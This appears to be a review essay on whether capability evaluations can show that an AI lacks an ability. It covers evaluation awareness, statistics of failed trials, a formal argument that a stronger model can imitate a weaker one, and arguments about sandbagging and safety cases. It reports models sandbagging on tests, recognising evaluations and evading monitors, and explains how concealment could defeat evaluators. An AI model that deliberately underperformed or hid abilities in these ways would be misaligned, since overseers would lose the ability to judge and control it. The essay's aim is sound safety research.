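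Rates of evaluation awareness are hard to compare between reports. Three OpenAI system cards give 22.1%, 43% and 27.7% for versions of GPT-5.5, presumably because the tests, versions and reasoning effort differed. Differences within a single comparison are more informative. OpenAI reports that, at the second-highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Ivanov notes in a forum post that strong evaluation awareness was one of its reasons.

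### Whether such studies overread prompted behaviour

Some researchers doubt that these experiments are about concealment at all. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1970s. Nim Chimpsky's trainers believed that he was producing sentences until the project's leader reviewed the recordings and found that they had been prompting his signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think that the study of AI models is repeating such mistakes. They work at the UK's AISI, as do most of the researchers behind the auditing game.

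The critics' main example is an experiment in which van der Weij and colleagues instructed or trained models to underperform, and the models did. A much more ordinary explanation is that models tend to follow instructions, which would give a government little reason to worry. The critics see a similar difficulty in an earlier Apollo study. Researchers prompted a model with the goal of advancing mathematics and also told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model did worse and wrote in its trace that it needed to underperform. Whether that counts as scheming or as obeying a prompt with two conflicting messages depends on how the model weighs them, and no one had a theory of that.

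This criticism is convincing about propensity, because an experiment that tells a model to fail can't show how often models would fail deliberately without being told to. But van der Weij and colleagues also showed that a model *can* underperform selectively, which is enough to worry an evaluator. A developer who wanted to pass a safety test could instruct or train a model to do this, and the resulting low score would not be evidence that the model lacked the ability.

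The criticism also applies to reassuring results. If a drop in the score shows only that a model followed the hint in its prompt, a steady score may show only that it ignored the hint. Qwen, for example, scored high in Cacioli's experiments because it didn't do what the prompt asked. GPT-5.5 may have had no tendency to protect its abilities, or it may not have treated the warning as a reason to act.

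Summerfield and colleagues also object to the term "evaluation awareness". In one study, models did better than chance at judging whether transcripts came from tests. They argue that this doesn't show that a model knows it is being tested, just as an image classifier's ability to sort indoor from outdoor scenes doesn't show that it knows where its own computer is. The objection is weaker against Apollo's figures, because they come from what GPT-5.5 wrote about its own situation during the test and include a comparison without the incentive. It still applies to anyone who treats a reasoning trace as a direct report of what the model believes.

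Better control conditions, which the critics also call for, could settle more of the dispute. In Apollo's test, for example, an evaluator could keep the warning about scores above 50% but make the consequence trivial, such as printing the results in a different colour. A model that did worse only when it stood to lose an ability would be responding to the consequence. If a model's score fell just as much under the trivial warning, it would probably be treating any mention of a threshold as an instruction to stay below it.

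## Whether testing can show that a capability is absent

A model's failure on every attempt at a task is weaker evidence that it can't do the task than it seems. This is true even if the evaluator has dealt with refusals, faulty parsers and output limits and has found no sign of sandbagging, and even if the model did its best.

### Zero successes in 100 tries

A model that never produces a correct answer in testing may still be able to produce one occasionally. After 100 independent failures, its success rate could still be as high as about 3% per try, at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 tries about 5% of the time.

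If tries are independent, a model with a 3% chance of success per try would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. A model with a 0.3% chance would fail 100 tries in a row about 74% of the time, but would still have a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 1,000 tries is below 10%, the evaluator would need about 28,000 failures in a row.

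A long run of failed attempts to elicit a behaviour is still useful for ruling out that the behaviour is common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result shows on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts has only about a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful replies to all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a rate of one in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time.

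These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmarks often contain many variations of one template. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to only about 150 independent ones, and the highest compatible rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Similarly, if an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, they count together as one trial.

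Developers also count different things when they report zero successes. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared some of these reports. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task, Anthropic counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a task as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. A developer that reports 0% without giving the number of runs may also have rounded down a small rate.

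For a long task, evaluators often divide the work into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an evaluator can conclude if all of these runs fail. It uses a published record in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record is enough to conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 185 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record supports that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

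The difference is so large because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs four in total. Forty failures are barely compatible with a success rate as high as about 9% at each milestone. At that rate, an agent has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of succeeding four times in a row, but an agent that keeps its progress has a 0.8% chance of finishing within ten attempts and 1.2% within eleven.

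The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than it was from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this assumption. An agent that learns from its failed attempts would violate it. They also cite earlier work that found milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

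### The argument that tests give no upper bound

More tries can shrink the statistical margin, but only for the set-up that the evaluator used. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that behavioural tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper bound.

A success gives a lower bound on a system's capability, because a system that has completed a task without cheating can complete that task, at least under the conditions of the test. The result may not carry over to other work, though. A system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions of the same kind, but attackers' tasks don't come from a standard set, and the system may do much better or worse on them.

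The argument against upper bounds has three premises:

1. The system failed in every set-up that the evaluators tried.
2. It might have succeeded with other prompts, tools or harnesses, or with further training.
3. The evaluators have no principled way to tell how close they came to the best set-up.

It follows that the failures do not limit what the system can do.

Barnett and Thiergart support the second premise with a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common kind of software flaw. It originally exploited 5% of the flaws, but with a new harness it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. They add that a model can pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in testing might complete the whole task in use. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already warned that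 models sometimes have capabilities that researchers don't know about.

The third premise matters most, because evaluators who could recognise the best set-up could stop once they reached it. METR's rule for when to stop improving a set-up comes closest to a test for this, but it relies on the evaluators to judge whether anyone else would do much better.

The argument succeeds if an upper bound has to be a proof. But Barnett and Thiergart also claim that failures are not strong evidence that a capability is missing, and their example doesn't establish that. The 5% score came from a weak set-up, so we can infer little from it about failures that remain after months of serious effort.

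Kaur suggests a way to measure how strongly such failures indicate that a model lacks an ability. The evaluators first try their method on a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Suppose, to use Kaur's illustrative figures, that a red team's campaign finds a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it and seems to find it in 10% of those that don't. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. If evaluators began with even odds, one failed campaign would lower the probability that the model has the ability to 10%, and three independent failures would lower it to about 0.1%.

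However, campaigns that use the same methods tend to miss the same things, so three failures to find a capability may be little more evidence of its absence than one. The reference model also has to resemble the model under test. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and holds back, but the reference model did not, the 90% figure is too high. Kaur found that laboratories often build suitable reference models but hardly ever report how often their methods work on these models.

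Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, because people can only misuse abilities that they manage to draw out. If evaluators are better at this than any likely attacker, their failure to draw out an ability is evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators may have access to a version without safety training or be able to fine-tune the model, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. This comparison doesn't work for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no person has found. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation in the same way.

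### A sharper model can pass for a duller one

Barnett and Thiergart's argument concerns how hard evaluators try. In the single-author preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that evaluators are also limited by what they can perceive. He describes every agent, whether a model or a person, by how it groups its inputs, and calls this grouping the agent's partition. Two inputs belong to the same group if the agent can't tell them apart, in which case it has to reply to both in the same way.

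In an invented example, the only possible inputs are four short programs. Programs 1 and 2 are in Python, and programs 3 and 4 are in C. Only programs 1 and 3 contain a security flaw. The evaluator can see which language a program is in but can't see flaws. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator sends a program and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that program, which here means any program in the same language.

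Three models take the test. The sharp model can distinguish all four programs, the language-only model can detect only the language, and the flaw-only model can detect only whether there is a flaw. The table lists the program each one returns.

| Program sent | Sharp model | Language-only model | Flaw-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Python, flawed) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (Python, sound) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
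| 3 (C, flawed) | 4 | 4 | 1, fails |
| 4 (C, sound) | 4 | 4 | 2, fails |

The sharp model passes by identifying the language and returning the sound program in that language. Its replies are the same as the language-only model's, so the evaluator can't tell that the sharp model can also detect flaws. The flaw-only model can't distinguish program 1 from program 3, so it has to return the same program for both, which will be in the wrong language for one of them.

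A pass therefore shows that a model can tell apart everything the evaluator can, but not how much more it can distinguish. Mahran proves that no other test this evaluator can mark would reveal more about the model's partition. He also points out that failing the echo test is a poor sign of concealment, because an evaluator who relied on it would accuse the honest flaw-only model and clear the sharp model, the only one hiding something.

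A better evaluator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator can see flaws too, and asks whether each program has one. The language-only model has to give the same answer for both Python programs, and the same answer for both C programs. If it always answers "no", it gets two out of four right. The sharp model can also answer "no" all four times, and then even an evaluator who knows every correct answer can't tell the two models apart.

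The general proof is brief. Let *P*<sub>B</sub>(*s*) be what a sharp model B perceives of an input *s*, and *P*<sub>C</sub>(*s*) what a weaker model C perceives. If B can tell apart every pair of inputs that C can, then some function *h* turns B's perception into C's by discarding the extra detail. If C replies with *E*<sub>C</sub>(*P*<sub>C</sub>(*s*)), B can reply with

$$E_C\big(h(P_B(s))\big) = E_C\big(P_C(s)\big)$$

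which is C's reply to every input. An exact imitation of a weaker model therefore leaves no trace in behaviour, however good the evaluator is and however many prompts it tries. The reverse is impossible, because C can't recover detail that it never perceived.

### What the theory leaves out

Almost by definition, an evaluator can't tell two models apart if they always give the same replies. Mahran shows that a model that can tell more inputs apart than another can always give the same replies as the other. How far this applies to real models depends on several assumptions.

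The theory is about telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence. A program that copies its input passes every echo test without understanding anything. Similarly, a model must be able to tell flawed programs from sound ones to reliably report which are flawed, but it may still be unable to exploit the flaws.

The proof shows that an imitation exists, but not that the model can compute it. To pass for a weaker model on 10,000 questions, a model has to predict which ones the weaker model would get wrong and what wrong answers it would give. If it predicts badly, an evaluator who knows the weaker model well could notice, but one with no particular weaker model in mind might only see an unusual pattern of mistakes.

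Mahran also assumes that a reply depends only on the current input, which excludes most agents. He treats each pair of inputs as either completely distinct or identical to the model, although real models may only partly confuse them. Randomness in the replies also makes detection less certain. A flaw-only model that replied at random could pass on both program 1 and program 3 with a probability of at most one in four. If the evaluator sends each program *m* times, the probability of passing every time is at most 4<sup>−*m*</sup>. Even without randomness, the evaluator catches the model only by testing both members of a pair that the model confuses, and no one can test every possible input.

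Exact concealment is thus possible in principle but may be very hard to achieve. Mahran cites experiments by Li and colleagues (2025), in which models sandbagged while a monitor read their reasoning traces and answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. Even then, most attempts were far from an exact imitation.

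Probing the model's internal states has a similar one-sided limit. If a probe gives different readings for programs 1 and 2, the model's states for them must differ. If the readings match, the model may still represent the flaw in a way the probe doesn't detect. Matching readings would show that the distinction is absent from those states only if the probe lost none of the information in them.

The theoretical results are more encouraging for pathways that the model can't influence. Suppose a model controls its reasoning trace but not the log of the commands it runs. If it finds a flaw by running a test on the suspicious line, the log will contradict a trace in which it claims not to have looked. If it finds the flaw just by reading the code, the log will be the same as if it had found nothing, and the model can leave the discovery out of its trace. Mahran proves that a model can hide, through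 a pathway it controls, only the distinctions that all the other pathways miss. This result holds only if the evaluator checks the pathways against each other and the model leaves the other pathways undisturbed. Asking the model to explain itself adds no protection of this kind, because the explanation is more text that the model controls.

Mahran concludes that arguing from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that the model cooperated. But his theorem concerns a model that stays fixed. Fine-tuning and added noise change the model, so they can reveal concealment that no prompt would.

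### How a developer could defend an upper bound

Redwood Research argues that a developer can't prove that a model has no hidden ability, but can support an upper bound on its capabilities by listing the reasons it might underperform and arguing that none of them applies. Helpful-only training should fix habits that lower performance on many tasks, which leaves sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on a few important tests. The developer can argue either that such sandbagging is unlikely or that further training on the dangerous task would have removed it.

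A Redwood Research post describes three kinds of evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. One is that the model can't work out how or why to sandbag. Language models seemed barely on the edge of such reasoning at the time of the post, but this kind of evidence has since weakened the most. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to keep abilities that it needed, and GPT-5.5 recognised some of the tests as tests for sandbagging. Developers can no longer assume that a leading model is incapable of this reasoning.

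Another kind of evidence is a smooth scaling trend. If each larger model in a series has done better than the last, a model that is holding back might fall visibly below the curve, and it would struggle to match the expected score exactly. Redwood Research concedes that many abilities don't follow a predictable trend. Even with a good trend, moderate sandbagging can escape notice. For example, if the trend predicts a score between 50 and 70, a model that could score 60 can score 52 without looking unusual. The comparison also requires a reliable score for the new model, which METR did not have for GPT-5.6 Sol.

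The remaining evidence is the capability profile, meaning which tasks a model passes and which it fails. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that solves hard problems and fails easy ones may be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Redwood Research cites van der Weij and colleagues' 2024 experiments as evidence that such patterns can make sandbagging very easy to detect. Mahran cites the same experiments as evidence that models can learn to approximate a weaker model's profile. Both can be right, because crude underperformance, such as Llama 3 8B favouring option E, is easy to detect, while a model trained to imitate a weaker one may not be. The profile doesn't help with abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as a model manipulating its own activations to fool a probe.

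Redwood Research adds that sandbagging models face a dilemma. A model that holds back on only a few tasks produces an odd pattern of results, but one that holds back on many will stop doing so when developers train it to perform better. This argument seems most persuasive for commercially valuable skills such as programming, which developers constantly work to improve. Developers have little reason to train a model to collude with other models, so sandbagging on that skill could persist.

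### Where training may fail to remove sandbagging

If a developer can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, it has to argue that a model that would hold back on the test would also hold back during training, that the training penalises this, and that the penalty is enough to remove the behaviour.

The claim that the model would also hold back during training is weak when it holds back on only a few tasks. Suppose a model holds back on four of 20 dangerous tasks, and the developer randomly picks ten for training. The chance that all four end up in the test set is only about 4%. If the model holds back on a single task and half the tasks are used for training, the chance is 50%, however many tasks there are. This is still a problem, since training on a different task failed to bring out the hidden capabilities of the model called Oak in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game.

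A related worry is that developers could supply too few demonstrations for each task. This now looks less serious, because one demonstration per test was enough in the same game, though researchers had deliberately installed the locks in it.

Training and testing can also differ in ways that the model can detect. When a developer fine-tunes a model on human demonstrations, the model continues text that people wrote, but in a test it continues its own. If it can recognise its own writing, it could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still deliberately underperform in the test. Redwood Research suggests mixing human passages into the model's text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which kind will come next. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own attempts, but the model could avoid trying strategies that work, so training would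 never reward them. Later findings on evaluation awareness make this concern more serious because they show that some models often detect what kind of situation they are in, though not that models recognise their own writing.

Training can't penalise underperformance that the people overseeing it don't recognise. If a model is better than its graders, they may accept mediocre work as its best. If it is better than the people who write the demonstrations, copying those demonstrations will limit its performance. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered, for which no demonstrations exist. Redwood Research replies that people can compensate with effort, for example by spending a week on an action that takes the model five minutes.

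This concern has become more pressing as models have improved. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic announced a model in April 2026 that it described as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Hacking is still relatively easy to grade, because a grader can run an attack and see whether it works without being able to devise it. Weak graders are a bigger problem for tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, where no program can check whether the model did its best.

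Redwood Research's argument can still support an upper bound on abilities that people can demonstrate or check. For other abilities, or when a model holds back on one unusual task, the developer can do little more than assume that the bound holds.

### What an inability argument has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many safety cases rest on inability, the claim that the system can't do something harmful even if someone wants it to. Readers can judge such a case only if it states the assumptions it depends on, which include at least the following.

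| Assumption | What would support it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system is at least as capable as any that people will build with the model | Tests with the best known harness and tools | Someone builds a better harness |
| Success on the test tasks is no harder than success on the real ones | Comparison with real incidents | The real task has an easier route that the test left out |
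| The evaluators searched at least as well as any likely attacker | A comparison of skills, time and access, and results on a positive control | An attacker steals the weights |
| The model did its best, or training removed any underperformance | The arguments about sandbagging and training, and pathways the model doesn't control | The model holds back only on the test tasks |
| The number of failures is large enough for the number of tries in use | A count of independent trials, and an account of what each failure costs | Attackers can afford more tries or keep their progress |

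The case needs all five of these to be true. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, they would all be true only about 77% of the time. Some are easier to defend when the claim is narrow. A developer may be able to argue that users of a particular chatbot, who can only type prompts and are limited to 50 tries a day, can't use it to break into a bank. It would have much more trouble arguing that nobody could ever do so with the same weights.

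A developer may be unable to run enough tests to detect very rare harms. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in one in 100,000 trials on average, an evaluator needs about 300,000 independent trials to keep the chance of missing it below 5%. If the developer can't run that many, Kaur recommends that it state openly that clean results can't rule out the harm and name the other evidence it relies on.

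A safety margin allows for some error in these assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a system becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of tasks, and the evaluators think better elicitation would add at most 15 points. They should then treat 45% as the limit. If they also expect new harnesses to add up to 10 points before the next test, the limit drops to 35%. These estimates could be much too low. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 66 points with a new harness, more than four times the 15 points allowed here for elicitation.

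Developers also use margins to get early warning about future models. They test for precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between them may be smaller than expected, so the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test. Or one underlying improvement may produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together, which leaves no warning period even with frequent tests.

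Repeated testing helps because a claim that a model can't do something can become false while the weights stay the same. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods with fixed conditions, and rerunning the evaluation as harnesses and training methods improve. This catches gains from methods the evaluators know about, but not a model that holds back in the same way each time. Testing after training also can't prevent harm that a model causes during training. The developer has to be able to act on a bad result, for example by restricting access, and it can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights.
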